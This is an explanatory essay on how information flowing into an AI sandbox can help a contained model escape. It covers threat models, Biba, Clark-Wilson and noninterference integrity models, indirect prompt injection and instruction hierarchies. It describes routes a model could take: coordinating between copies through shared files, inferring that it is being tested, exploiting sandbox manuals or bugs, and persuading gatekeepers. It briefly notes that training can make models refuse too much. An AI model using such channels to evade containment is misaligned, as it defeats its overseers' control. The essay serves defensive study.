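# Inbound information channels as an escape route for contained AI systems

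## Why data flowing into a sandbox is a security matter

An inbound channel is any path by which information from outside a sandbox reaches the AI model inside it. Sandbox operators intend some of these paths, such as web search results, but others exist by accident, such as the time a server takes to answer. Researchers who work on inbound channels study how arriving data can affect the model or be useful to it, whereas people usually associate containment with what a model can send, change or break. The subject draws on computer security, which has studied related problems since the 1970s, and on a smaller literature about confining very capable AI, which was mostly theoretical until the incidents of 2026 made it practically important.

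### What a sandbox controls

A sandbox is an isolated computing environment that limits what a program inside it can reach. The security glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes it as a tightly controlled environment that allows an untrusted application only essential permissions, usually restricting its access to files or the network. A contained model is an AI model that runs in a sandbox so that it can affect the outside only through approved paths.

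Most of the models at issue work as agents, which proceed in steps by calling tools and reading the results. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes an agent system as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that equips the model with tools. A tool is a function the model can call, such as a web search, a calculator or a command line. The model writes a call, and the scaffolding runs it and pastes the result into the model's context window, which is the text the model can take into account at one time. The window holds the developer's instructions, the user's request, the model's own earlier steps and the tool results in one sequence, and the model processes all of it again before producing the next step.

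Conventional programs try to keep instructions separate from the data they process, whereas a model's context window holds both as text. Developers mark the source of each piece of text and train models to treat it accordingly, but this learned behavior can fail. A sandbox can therefore enforce all its permissions correctly and still let in a document that changes what the model does next.

NIST's *information security* entry defines confidentiality as preserving authorised restrictions on access and disclosure, and integrity as guarding against improper modification or destruction. Someone who copies a company's payroll file breaks its confidentiality, while changing one bank account number in the file breaks its integrity, even if no outsider ever sees it. For systems that act on what they read, it works better to define integrity more widely, as the requirement that untrusted sources do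 not influence what should be trusted, because a hostile web page can redirect an agent without modifying any stored file.

Incoming data is mainly an integrity problem. It also raises an unusual confidentiality problem, because some information should be kept from the model itself. Operators may not want a model to learn which test it is taking or what software contains it.

### Four inbound channels

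Most of what an agent reads is probably tool output. When an agent runs a program's tests, it gets back a list of passes and failures, along with file names, version numbers and error messages that nobody chose to include.

Retrieved documents are the pages, files and emails that an agent opens during a task. For example, an agent asked to compare washing machines might open a shop's page containing customer reviews, which anyone can write.

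Timing signals carry information through when an event happens, regardless of the event's content. If a search takes ten seconds on Monday morning and one second at midnight, the difference gives some indication of how busy the server is, although nobody built the search to report that.

Operators also reveal information about the sandbox. When an engineer types "try again, the disk was full last time", the message helps with the task, but it shows that a person is watching, that this is a repeat run, and that the machine has limited disk space.

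Inbound data might help a contained model in three ways. The first is coordination. Separate running copies of a model may all read from the same store of files or logs, so one copy can pick up what another leaves there. The second is awareness of its situation, including whether it is in a test, who is supervising it, and what kind of machine it runs on. The third is exploitation, where incoming data either describes a weakness in the container or triggers a flaw in the software that handles the data. Some channels fit more than one category. For example, a single error message could serve both awareness and exploitation.

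### Two threat models

A threat model describes who might attack a system, what they are able to do, and what they are trying to achieve. Inbound data has two threat models, and treating them as one causes much confusion.

In one threat model, the model would do its user's task if left alone, but an outsider plants text where the model will read it. The standard case is indirect prompt injection, in which the model follows text in a document or tool output as if it were an instruction from its user. In the other threat model, the model itself is untrustworthy. It pursues something its operators would not approve of, and it uses incoming data to undermine its containment, even if nobody has tampered with that data.

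NIST draws roughly this line in its request, which separates attacks through adversarial data from the risk that uncompromised models threaten security anyway, for instance through misaligned objectives or specification gaming (meeting the letter of a goal while defeating its purpose). NIST's shorter description of the request refers to models that may take harmful actions "even in the absence of adversarial inputs". NIST treats models with backdoors, hidden behaviours that someone has planted on purpose, separately. These models don't fit neatly into either category, because an outsider plants the behaviour but the operators are left with an untrustworthy model. It seems wisest to defend against a backdoored model as an untrustworthy one.

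The distinction matters because a good defence under one threat model can be worthless under the other. For example, the installation manual for the software that runs the sandbox poses very little risk of an outside attack, because a known vendor wrote it, it is accurate, and it contains no planted commands. A filter that looks for planted commands would correctly let it through, yet the manual is among the worst things to give an untrustworthy model. A product review with a hidden instruction endangers a well-meaning agent, but an untrustworthy model gains little from it.

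The same applies to the mitigations in the NIST request. An instruction hierarchy trains a model to rank its developer's and user's instructions above other text it reads, so it works only to the extent that the model follows that ranking. Least privilege, the rule that each component gets only the permissions its job requires, works regardless of how the model behaves, provided the software that enforces it has no vulnerabilities. Defences outside the model therefore carry over from one threat model to the other much better than defences inside the model.

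### Where the concern came from

The older concern was about data flowing out. In 1973 the computer scientist Butler Lampson posed the confinement problem, in which a customer must give a program private data in order to use it, and wants a guarantee that the program will not pass the data to anyone else. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) restates this problem for AI agents.

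The philosopher David Chalmers drew attention to information flowing in during a talk at the Singularity Summit in October 2009. The "singularity" is an intelligence explosion, in which machines that can design better machines soon surpass human intelligence. Chalmers thought simulated evolution was the most likely route to such machines, and proposed a "leakproof" version of it. *The Leakproof Singularity and Simulation* (Wood, 2009), a report posted the day after the talk, lists four conditions: create the AI in simulated worlds, allow no "red pills" (which let people leave the simulation in the film *The Matrix*), allow no external input, and go slow. The report also quotes Chalmers from the talk: "The key to controllable singularity is preventing information from leaking in".

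As Wood reports it, the ban on input is meant to prevent persuasion. People need to see what happens inside the simulation, but the intelligences inside must not be able to tell how people react, or they could use those reactions to manipulate their observers into letting them out. The observers' responses are therefore an inbound channel, and arguably the most dangerous one in the proposal.

Commenters on Wood's post raised objections within weeks. The most practical came from the writer gwern, who argued that a simulation able to grow an AI would need constant data input and intervention, since far simpler systems already need so much upkeep. Gwern added that programs had often managed to detect whether they were running on a virtual machine. Both points still hold. Even people who sincerely want to keep out external input find it hard to do so, and a simulated world tends to contain signs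 that it is simulated.

*Leakproofing the singularity* (Yampolskiy, 2011) examines Chalmers's proposal from a computer science perspective. It defines an "Artificial Intelligence Confinement Problem", reviews existing solutions and their shortcomings, and proposes a protocol for a more secure confinement environment. The stated aim is only that the protocol might delay the harmful effects of a singularity while people still benefit from the superintelligence. Because people can't benefit unless some information crosses the boundary, Yampolskiy classifies levels of communication by how much information they share, and develops the idea of "safe questions" that people could put to such a system. Chalmers's conditions, by contrast, allowed no inbound information.

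In *The Singularity: A Reply to Commentators*, Chalmers praised Yampolskiy's analysis and its link to Lampson's work, but disagreed with one claim, that the AI should never be released even if there is reason to believe it is benign. Chalmers expected that someone would eventually produce an unconfined system of that kind, and thought it better for the first one to be benign.

Later writers also considered inbound information. *Guillotine* (2025), a design for software that isolates malicious models, describes the "AI box" of earlier debates as limiting "what the model could learn and do". A survey, *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024), lists "information in-leaking" among its concerns about escape because knowledge of the external world could help an AI find and exploit vulnerabilities.

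### From philosophy to engineering

*The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) lists the requirements for a working container for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as a person at most cognitive tasks. The first requirement is to prevent unintended input and output channels. Easily overlooked examples include radio interference, deleted files that remain on a disk, and information that persists from one test to the next. The paper also requires test isolation, so that experiments on the same hardware cannot communicate with each other.

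A further requirement, reproducibility, makes debugging easier and can also help detect unrecorded inbound data. The same inputs should give the same result, with any randomness coming from a known starting value. If a rerun on the recorded inputs gives a different result, something may have reached the system that nobody recorded.

Babcock and colleagues think that an air gap, which physically disconnects a machine from outside networks, is not enough. It reduces the number of channels but does not protect the integrity of the test data or the hardware. Developers also tend to make unplanned connections when a technical problem gets in their way.

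The paper's main illustration is a system trained only to get a high score at *Super Mario Brothers*. The game's bugs are as much a part of this system's world as electricity is of ours. It might use them to break out of the game and then out of the simulated console, end up running on an ordinary server, and there discover that humanity and the internet exist. The scenario is invented and involves many steps, but it shows how flaws in an input, here the game itself, could be enough for an escape even if nobody sends the system a hostile document. It also implies that the tests needed to find out whether testing is safe may themselves be unsafe.

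On operator messages, the 2016 paper states flatly that people should not hold two-way conversations with an untrusted AGI once it passes some level of intelligence. The evidence for this is thin. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, played an AI in a role-playing exercise and persuaded people playing the gatekeeper to let him out, even though they had a financial incentive to refuse. Others repeated the result. These informal games between humans show that determined gatekeepers sometimes give in, but they don't measure what any model can do.

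In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) give the fullest treatment of what information to keep from a model. They point out that ordinary security work starts with a fairly clear idea of which information is sensitive, but that this is no longer clear when the program inside the sandbox may want to get out. Personal details about the researchers could help it escape, as could books on psychology or negotiation, texts on cybersecurity, and manuals for the hardware and software it runs on. A more capable system might learn psychology from novels, or work out its surroundings by experiment without any documents.

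They rank the remedies by how demanding they are. Light containment means leaving such material out, perhaps with a content filter, and relying on the researchers' discretion for the rest. Medium containment confines the model to a virtual environment with as few clues about the outside as possible. They think DeepMind's Atari-playing systems arguably already had such an environment. Medium containment can also mean stopping the model from accumulating information about its researchers between runs. Heavy containment would place all of the model's computation inside a virtual world, with a theoretical guarantee that a full description of that world reveals nothing significant about ours. They doubt that such a guarantee is obtainable.

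Withholding information from a contained system can look like security through obscurity, the discredited practice of relying on an attacker's ignorance. The guidelines argue that containment is different because researchers control all of the information the system learns from. That was a fair description of a program that learned from Atari screens, but today's language models absorb enormous amounts of human writing, including texts on security and psychology, before anyone puts them in a sandbox. Chalmers's ban on external input has the same problem. Operators can now withhold only the details of the particular machine, test and people involved, and whatever has happened since training ended.

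The benefit of that narrower secrecy depends on how much a model can infer from a few clues, and Babcock and colleagues found no agreement on this. Yudkowsky had speculated that a superintelligent mind could work out much of how the world works from very little data. Dileep George, a co-founder of the AI company Vicarious, held that knowledge requires a great deal of gradual observation. Babcock and colleagues also identify a conflict within safety research. A system meant to learn human values needs information about people's preferences, and the same information is useful for manipulating them.

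### The price of cutting off the data

The main objection to this is that a model cut off from all data is of little use. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) applies the objection to output, repeating Chalmers's own remark that a truly leakproof system, from which no information gets out, "is impossible, or at least pointless". *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024), also drawing on Chalmers, applies it to input, observing that a machine completely imprisoned in a virtual world cannot help with any real-world problem, because every fact about the real world is kept from it.

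Restricting inputs is the harder form of containment for current agents. An agent that repairs software needs error messages (tool outputs), documentation for the libraries involved (retrieved documents) and the user's answer when the request is ambiguous (operator messages). Removing these inputs would contain the agent very well, but it would also prevent the agent from doing its job.

Babcock and colleagues expected that any developer who adopted heavy containment would fall behind competitors, and that responsible researchers would accept only measures that kept costs within the same order of magnitude. They also worried that a researcher frustrated by a container's limitations would break something security-critical to get around them. If staff routinely bypass a rule against input, it may well be worse than a looser rule that they follow.

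*On Controllability of AI* goes further, reporting a general consensus among researchers that containment cannot work at all, along with a proof that the containment problem is incomputable. The proof shows only that no procedure can decide, for every possible program and input, whether running the program will harm people. It leaves open whether a particular sandbox with a restricted supply of data can contain a particular model doing a single job.

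Turchin (2021), in *Catching Treacherous Turn*, takes an intermediate position. The paper collects more than fifty containment ideas and arranges them in four levels of defence modelled on those of a nuclear power plant, with isolation from the outside world as the third. Turchin thinks the levels together could have a fairly high chance of containing a human-level system but may not contain a superintelligent one, and that they will eventually fail. There may be a safe operating range in which an AI is useful but not yet able to break out from the inside.

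Turchin also suggests rationing use. If each question put to a system carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disastrous error, the chance of no disaster after a thousand questions is about 90 per cent. Rationing suits an oracle that people consult on a few major problems. It works badly for agents, because if each tool result counts as one use with the same error rate, the chance of no disaster after a hundred thousand results is about 0.005 per cent. The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, which they are not when an attacker finds an input that works and sends it again.

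## Integrity models and the flow of untrusted data

Rationing limits how often outside data reaches a model. An older approach from computer security lets the data in and controls what it can affect. Researchers developed it in the 1970s and 1980s for military and commercial computers, and people who design defences for AI agents still build on the resulting integrity models.

These models can be compared using a simple case in which an agent maintains a company's price list. The company's ordering software relies completely on the list, so only a few employees and the agent may edit it. The agent opens a supplier's web page, which the company doesn't control, finds a new price for printer paper, and tries to write that price into the list. The agent and the list are trusted, and the page is untrusted.

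### Bell-LaPadula and its mirror image

David Elliott Bell and Leonard LaPadula developed the best-known confidentiality model in 1973, for the US military's system of classified information. The model distinguishes subjects, which are running programs, from objects, such as files, which hold information. Every subject s and object o has a security level sl, such as secret or top secret. Two rules do most of the work:

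- s may read o only if sl(o) ≤ sl(s) ("no read up").
- s may write to o only if sl(s) ≤ sl(o) ("no write down").

A program running at the secret level can't read a top secret file or copy a secret file into a public one, even if a spy wrote the program. Information can therefore move only from lower levels to higher ones.

These rules do not protect the price list from the web page. If the list is a company secret and the page is public, copying from the page to the list moves information upwards, which Bell-LaPadula allows.

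Kenneth Biba addressed the opposite problem in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977). MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, was helping the US Air Force design a secure version of the Multics operating system. Biba's example is a database of interstate transport routes. Many unimportant programs need to read it, but logistics programs depend on it in a national emergency, so hardly anyone should be able to change it. A single security level can't express both requirements.

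Biba therefore gave each subject and object a second label, an integrity level il. An object's integrity level depends on how much damage someone could do by sabotaging it, and a subject's depends on how far its user can be trusted. The strict integrity policy reverses both of the Bell-LaPadula rules:

- s may read o only if il(s) ≤ il(o) ("no read down").
- s may write to o only if il(o) ≤ il(s) ("no write up").

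A further rule stops a subject from calling on the services of a more trusted subject.

The ban on writing up prevents direct sabotage, and the ban on reading down prevents indirect sabotage, in which a trusted program takes in bad data and then does the damage itself, as in indirect prompt injection. Biba compares direct sabotage to a knife attack and indirect sabotage to poison hidden in someone's food.

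Together, the two rules guarantee that information never ends up anywhere more trusted than where it started, however many programs handle it. Suppose information starts in object o₁ and passes through a chain of subjects and objects to oₙ₊₁. At each step, subject sᵢ reads oᵢ and writes to oᵢ₊₁, so il(oᵢ₊₁) ≤ il(sᵢ) ≤ il(oᵢ). Combining these inequalities gives il(oₙ₊₁) ≤ il(o₁).

Biba counts running a program as a kind of reading, because a subject gets its instructions by observing the object that contains them. Operating systems usually separate permission to read a file from permission to run it. Biba's definition matters more for language models than it did for Multics, because a rule about what a model may read is also a rule about what may instruct it.

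### Looser versions of Biba's rules

Strict integrity puts many objects out of a trusted program's reach, and Biba described several alternatives. Under the low-water-mark policy, a subject may read anything, but each read can lower its integrity level:

i(s) := min(i(s), i(o))

Here i is short for il. The i(s) on the right is the subject's level before the read, i(o) is the level of the object it reads, and min picks the lower of the two. Levels can also include categories such as logistics or budgeting, so neither of two levels may be above the other, in which case min gives the highest level that lies below both. A subject's level can fall but never rise, and the ban on writing up still applies, using the subject's new level.

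A variant applies the same rule to objects, so that a file's level also falls when a less trusted subject writes to it. This makes a bad change visible but doesn't prevent it. Biba thought the variant unsuitable for computer systems because careless programs would gradually bring everything down to the lowest level. An audit version blocks nothing and records how far each file's level would have fallen, as a measure of possible corruption.

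The ring policy keeps all levels fixed, lets subjects read anything, and retains only the ban on writing up, so each program has to check what it reads. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, the ring policy relies on subjects to process their inputs correctly, while the low-water-mark policies rely on them only not to introduce bad information of their own and allow for the possibility that what they read will contaminate them. An agent whose only protection is its training to ignore instructions in documents is, in effect, running under the ring policy.

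The policies treat the price list very differently:

| Policy | Reading the web page | Writing the price to the list | Levels afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell-LaPadula (public page, secret agent and list) | Allowed | Allowed | Unchanged |
| Strict integrity | Blocked | Allowed, but the agent has no price to write | Unchanged |
| Low-water-mark | Allowed | Blocked | Agent demoted |
| Low-water-mark with objects | Allowed | Allowed | Agent and list demoted |
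| Ring | Allowed | Allowed | Unchanged |

When the list drops an integrity level, the ordering software drops too as soon as it reads the list. Only strict integrity and the basic low-water-mark policy keep the supplier's text out of a trusted list, and under both the agent fails at its job.

### Low-water-mark on a working computer

*LOMAC* (Fraser, 2001) describes an add-on that applied the low-water-mark policy to ordinary Linux machines. It used two levels, high for system programs and their configuration files, and low for users' files and downloads. LOMAC treated every network connection as a low-level file, so a high-level program dropped to the low level as soon as it read anything from the network. From then on it couldn't modify high-level files, even with full administrator rights.

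As Fraser acknowledges, LOMAC can't tell a program that has read untrusted data and is working normally from one that an attacker has taken over, so it demotes both. This makes the policy robust, since nobody has to recognise an attack, but it also means that LOMAC demotes programs for harmless reading just as it does for harmful reading.

LOMAC slowed the system only slightly, and building the Linux kernel took about 3 per cent longer. Fraser also reports reinstalling LOMAC on a colleague's workstation and forgetting to mention it. The colleague, a highly experienced user, didn't notice for eleven days, though he used the machine only lightly in that time.

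LOMAC still needed exceptions. One program had to change network settings on instructions from a remote server, which LOMAC was built to prevent. Another had to carry messages from low-level programs into the high-level system log. Administrators also needed to log in remotely. Fraser put the programs that did these jobs on a short list of programs that LOMAC never demoted, and accepted that an attacker who took over one of them could harm the protected part of the system. Fraser also supplied a tool, lup, that let an administrator copy a downloaded file into the protected area, presumably after checking it by hand.

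Demotion can also break programs partway through a task. A program might open a trusted file for writing, then read an untrusted one and lose the ability to write to the trusted file. This is called self-revocation, and few programs have code to handle it. Stony Brook University's *Self-revocation Free Downgrading (SRFD)* is a Linux add-on that avoids the problem by refusing to open the untrusted file. The program still fails, but earlier and at a point where programmers expect failures. In the price list example, SRFD would block the web page while the agent had the list open.

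### Clark-Wilson and the certified procedure

The policies described so far depend on where data came from, not what it contains. In 1987 David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney proposed a model based on how businesses keep their accounts. NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* describes the workshop, held that October, as a direct response to their paper.

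The Clark-Wilson model has four parts:

- Constrained data items are the records that the system must keep valid, such as account balances.
- Unconstrained data items are everything else, including whatever users or outsiders send in.
- Transformation procedures are the only programs that may change constrained items, and each must take the records from one valid state to another.
- Integrity verification procedures check that the records are valid at a given moment, for example that the books balance.

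The system keeps a list of which users may run which procedures on which records. Separation of duty means that whoever certifies a procedure may not also run it, so that fraud takes at least two people. Procedures must also log enough for someone to reconstruct what they did.

Outside data enters through a transformation procedure, which must validly convert an unconstrained item into a constrained one or reject it, whatever the item's value. Accepting data this way is a form of endorsement, a deliberate decision to treat data from an untrusted source as trusted. Biba's strict policy, by contrast, does not let untrusted data in, whatever its value.

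In the example, the price list is constrained and the web page is unconstrained. The agent may read the page, but it can change the list only by calling a procedure that takes a product code and a price. The procedure checks that the product is already on the list and that the price is between £3.00 and £5.55, then writes the price and logs the change. It rejects anything else. A different employee has certified the procedure, and every night a verification procedure confirms that each product has exactly one price.

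The agent finishes the job and keeps its integrity level. The supplier gains some influence, because it can push the price up to £5.55, but it can't add a product or leave a message for the next program that reads the list.

Clark and Wilson's model is closer than Biba's to how real systems work. Biba's model treats a trusted process as dependent on any resource it reads, as Shankar, Jaeger and Sailer (2006) point out in *Toward Automated Information Flow Integrity Verification for Security Critical Applications*, but many trusted processes must accept some untrusted input to function. Their variant of Clark and Wilson's model, CW-Lite, drops the requirement to formally prove what each procedure does, which few developers could have met.

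### Noninterference

Biba's rules and the Clark-Wilson rules both govern access: who may read, write or run what. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, instead define security by what people can observe. They treat a system as a machine that receives a sequence w of commands from various users and shows each user some output. One group of users G does not interfere with another group G′ if, for every sequence w and every user u in G′,

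out(w, u) = out(purge(w), u)

Here out(w, u) is what u sees after the machine has carried out the command sequence w, and purge(w) is w with G's commands deleted. If out(w, u) always equals out(purge(w), u), u can't tell whether G did anything. For example, if G's attempts to create a file don't interfere with u, the system will always report to u that the file doesn't exist, whatever G has tried.

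For confidentiality, G contains the people with secrets and G′ contains the public. The integrity version puts untrusted sources in G, and puts in G′ anyone who relies on the trusted outputs. For a program f with a trusted input t and an untrusted input v, it comes down to

f(t, v₁) = f(t, v₂) for all t, v₁ and v₂

Changing the untrusted input must not change the trusted output. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so for them this requirement applies to the probabilities of the trusted outputs.

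Noninterference allows the agent to read the supplier's page, which strict integrity does not. But the price list must be the same whatever price the page shows, and whether or not the agent opens the page. The agent could copy the price into an untrusted notes file. It could not update the list, because that task requires the page to influence the list.

Noninterference can be more lenient than labels because it concerns influence. *Security Properties through the Lens of Modal Logic* (2023) gives the example of a program that makes sure an untrusted variable is zero and then copies it into a trusted variable. The paper counts this program as secure against the basic attacker, since the trusted variable always ends up as zero. Biba's rules would forbid the copy because the value came from an untrusted variable.

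This property is hard to get from a language model. *AgentSecBench* (2026), a benchmark for agent security, points out that the model computes each next word from the trusted and untrusted text together. Any word of the output might therefore depend on the web page, so a guarantee has to come from outside the model.

Goguen and Meseguer also had a way to express exceptions, which was to state exactly which influence is acceptable. They thought it unnecessarily dangerous to have "trusted processes" that may break the general policy in any way, which fairly describes the programs on LOMAC's list. Under their definition, group G affects G′ only through a named set of commands A if deleting all of G's commands outside A does not change what G′ sees. For the price list, A would contain only the command that submits a price, so their framework can express a Clark-Wilson procedure.

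Noninterference keeps data independent of untrusted input, while Clark-Wilson preserves some condition on the data. Birgisson, Russo and Sabelfeld distinguish these two kinds of integrity in *Unifying Facets of Information Integrity*. A price list could pass every nightly check and still show whatever price the supplier chose. It could also be independent of the supplier but full of typing errors.

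### Contamination as a quantity

Noninterference is all or nothing, so a single untrusted digit violates it as surely as a whole page of instructions. Clarkson and Schneider, in *Quantification of Integrity*, measure the amount instead. They define contamination as

C = I(Uᵢₙ, Tₒᵤₜ | Tᵢₙ)

Uᵢₙ stands for the untrusted inputs, Tᵢₙ for the trusted inputs and Tₒᵤₜ for the trusted outputs, and each of their possible values has a probability. I is mutual information, the amount you learn about one quantity by knowing another, measured here in bits. One bit is what you learn from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The vertical bar means "given", so the formula measures how much someone who already knows the trusted inputs can learn about the untrusted inputs from the trusted outputs. If the result is zero, the untrusted inputs had no effect on the trusted outputs.

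One of their examples shows why the part after the bar matters. A program takes one trusted bit and one untrusted bit, both random, and outputs 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The output alone reveals nothing about the untrusted bit, because it is 1 half the time whichever value the untrusted bit has. Someone who also knows the trusted bit can work out the untrusted one exactly, so contamination is 1 bit. For a single run, the calculation is −log₂[(½ × ½) / ½] = 1. The numerator multiplies the separate probabilities of the untrusted input and the output, and the denominator is the probability of both together, all given the trusted input.

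Contamination over several runs can be less than the sum of the contamination from each run. In another example, a program reveals whichever bits of a fixed untrusted number the user asks for. If the user asks for one bit, and then for that bit and another, the total contamination is 2 bits, although the two runs measured separately would give 1 and 2.

By this measure, the Clark-Wilson procedure lets one update carry at most log₂ 256 = 8 bits from the web page into the price list, because there are 256 prices from £3.00 to £5.55. If the agent could also add a 500-character note, with 8 bits per character, the limit would be about 4,000 bits higher. The note could easily hold a set of instructions, which 8 bits can't. Clarkson and Schneider suggest that the maximum contamination is also a channel capacity, the highest rate at which an attacker could reliably get information into the trusted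 output.

But the number of bits is a poor guide to the damage, since one bit is enough to decide whether a company pays an invoice. C can also mislead because it is an average. Suppose the agent handles 999 pages out of 1,000 identically, and one page makes it write something else. C is then only about 0.011 bits, but an attacker will choose to send that page. Clarkson and Schneider's measure for a single run gives about 10 bits for it, so it is more useful for a program that monitors an agent as it works.

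Contamination also doesn't measure damage unrelated to untrusted input. If random errors scramble the price list, contamination is zero. Clarkson and Schneider measure this damage separately as suppression, the loss of information about the correct output. A program that outputs the right answer with an untrusted comment attached has contamination, even if everyone ignores the comment, but no suppression.

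Researchers who measure information flow now rely less on averages of this kind. According to *Symbolic Quantitative Information Flow for Probabilistic Programs* (2024), measures based on Bayes vulnerability, an attacker's chance of guessing a secret correctly in one attempt, have become more prominent.

### How the models fare with agents

*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) considers agents that operate a computer through its screen, where trusted buttons and untrusted comments appear side by side. Strict integrity would require treating the whole screen as untrusted, which would protect the agent but make it useless. The paper instead proposes keeping the agent on trusted sites and hiding any text written by the sites' users. The agent may be unable to read a button if the filter hides too much, while missing even one comment lets an attacker's text through and breaks the integrity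 guarantee.

The low-water-mark policy lets the agent read, but it is an especially bad fit for language models. A single web page lowers the agent's level for the rest of the session because the page stays in the context window. Long-term memory makes this worse. In *ClawMMU* (2026), a memory system for agents, anything the agent derives from several sources gets the lowest authority among them, and only the owner can raise it. An agent that browses the web every day will soon have mostly untrusted notes in its memory. MITRE's report describes the policy as having "rather disagreeable behavior" and says that a demoted subject can't recover without being restarted. Restarting an agent means emptying its context window, which discards its work along with the untrusted data.

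Clark-Wilson works for prices because someone can define a valid price. Nobody has an equivalent procedure for free text. To certify one, you would have to show that it handles every possible paragraph of English validly, including paragraphs written to defeat it. Databases once had a similar weakness, in which text typed into a web form could act as a command. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that developers fixed it by setting the structure of the command before inserting the user's text. This works because database queries have a grammar that separates commands from data, which natural language lacks. Using a second language model to check the text doesn't solve the problem, because the text can steer that model too.

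Noninterference rules out any task in which untrusted data is supposed to matter. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) proposes a weaker goal for such tasks, in which the agent's decision should depend only on the task-relevant content of the untrusted data. An agent that reviews scientific papers should respond to a paper's results and ignore a hidden line asking for a high score. This goal is a sensible description of what people want, but someone still has to specify which content is relevant, which is most of the work in reviewing or ranking.

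### Who gets to decide

A good reply to these complaints is that each failure shows where a person or a checked program has to make a decision. Strict integrity requires someone to decide which sources are trustworthy before the agent reads anything. Under the low-water-mark policy, the decision comes when a demoted agent tries to change something important. Clark-Wilson requires someone to define a valid change in advance. Without an integrity policy, the language model makes all of these decisions and nobody checks them.

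LOMAC is decent evidence for this reply, because it had few exceptions and an administrator could understand the reason for each. Agents are a harder case because they routinely work with untrusted data. Narisetty and colleagues give the example of a user who tells an agent to read an email and, if it is a meeting request, add the meeting to a calendar. Current systems handle such cases by asking the user to approve the action. But people who see many requests tire and start approving them without much thought, and an attacker can tailor the email to the approver. Narisetty and colleagues think the deepest open problem in the area is determining which of these tasks can be secured.

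Another weakness of human approval is that untrusted text can influence the person judging it. *PerMIT* (2026), which protects agents' memory with machine-checked proofs, acknowledges that what an agent displays can steer what the user types next, which the system then accepts as trusted. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) borrows separation of duty as a partial answer, requiring at least two independent parties to support a piece of information before the system gives it more authority. This makes deception harder, but the parties are not very independent if they have read the same misleading page.

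It therefore seems best to save human attention for cases that no program can check. A program can approve the ordinary price changes, and an employee only needs to review the few that fall outside the range. The more an agent's outputs consist of numbers, dates and choices from a fixed list, the fewer decisions a tired person has to make.

All of these schemes also depend on correct initial labels. Systems generally treat whatever the user types as trusted, so they mislabel text that a user pastes from a web page. Narisetty and colleagues found that none of the defences they surveyed properly specified how to assign labels.

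The agent's own integrity label is the most questionable. Biba assumed that trusted programs had already been verified to behave properly, and left malicious or faulty programs to the field of program verification. Nobody can yet verify a large language model in that way. If the model may be untrustworthy, it should have a low integrity level from the start, and so should everything it can change without a check. Irvine and Levin's *A Cautionary Note Regarding the Data Integrity Capacity of Certain Secure Systems* makes the general point that a system can be trusted only with modifiable data whose integrity is no higher than that of its interface components.

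If the model is given the lowest integrity level, Biba's ban on reading down doesn't restrict it, because there is nothing below it to read. Biba's rules would therefore let an untrustworthy model read the manual for its own sandbox. Bell-LaPadula's rules would prevent this if the manual were marked secret and the model had no clearance.

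## Documents, tool outputs and operator messages that act as instructions

An operating system can keep trusted and untrusted files apart, but a language model reads its whole context window as one stream of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model performs the same operation on every stream. From the tokens x₁ to xₙ it computes a probability for each possible next token:

P(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

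The software around the model picks the next token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again. The user's request, a web page and the model's own notes are all part of the text that determines these probabilities, so any of them can change the result.

The markers that show who sent each message are tokens too. Well-written scaffolding can stop a web page from forging a marker, so the markers the model receives are usually accurate. But the model has only learned how much weight to give each source, and nothing inside it enforces that weighting.

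*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examined four personal agents, including OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent that runs on its owner's computer with access to files, email and other accounts. All four mixed trusted and untrusted data in a single context. Such agents usually come with written security advice for the model, but only the model applies that advice, so later text can override it.

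### From a web page to a changed action

Suppose a user asks an agent to find a lentil soup recipe and save a shopping list with quantities in cups. The recipe's author prefers metric units and has added a line asking any automated assistant that reads the page to use grams.

The agent fetches the page, and the scaffolding adds the text to the context window, marked as a tool result. The window then contains two requests about units. If training has worked, the model gives the page author's request little weight because of that marker. If not, the model may write a call that saves the list in grams, and the scaffolding carries it out like any other call.

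Every component outside the model worked correctly. The agent fetched pages and saved files, both of which it had permission to do. This is indirect prompt injection, even though nobody meant any harm and the result was only a mildly annoying shopping list. A malicious page could use the same method to make an agent send a payment or delete a folder.

The agent can't simply ignore the page, because it has to add the lentils on the page to the list. Sometimes the user wants the agent to follow a document's instructions, for example to install a program according to its manual. A model that never followed instructions in documents couldn't do that job. The agent has to work out which of the manual's instructions the user has authorized, which presumably include the installation steps but not a request to email the manual's author.

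### The ranking of sources

The instruction hierarchy that developers train into models usually has four ranks, from most to least authority:

- System: the rules that the model's maker sets for all uses.
- Operator: the company or team that has deployed the model for a particular job. For a contained model, this means the people who run the sandbox.
- User: the person who gives the model its task.
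- Tool output: search results, retrieved documents and anything else that a tool returns. It counts as information and has no authority of its own.

The names vary between developers, and in many products the top two ranks share one message. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the higher-ranked one; otherwise it should follow both. If the operator of a cooking website limits the model to food, a user can still ask for short answers but can't get help with a tax return.

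Developers teach the ranking by building conversations in which the sources give conflicting instructions and rewarding the model for following the right one. Some also use another program to generate new attacks during training. This training can make the model too cautious. A model that refused every task involving a suspicious document would get a perfect security score, so developers also have to measure usefulness.

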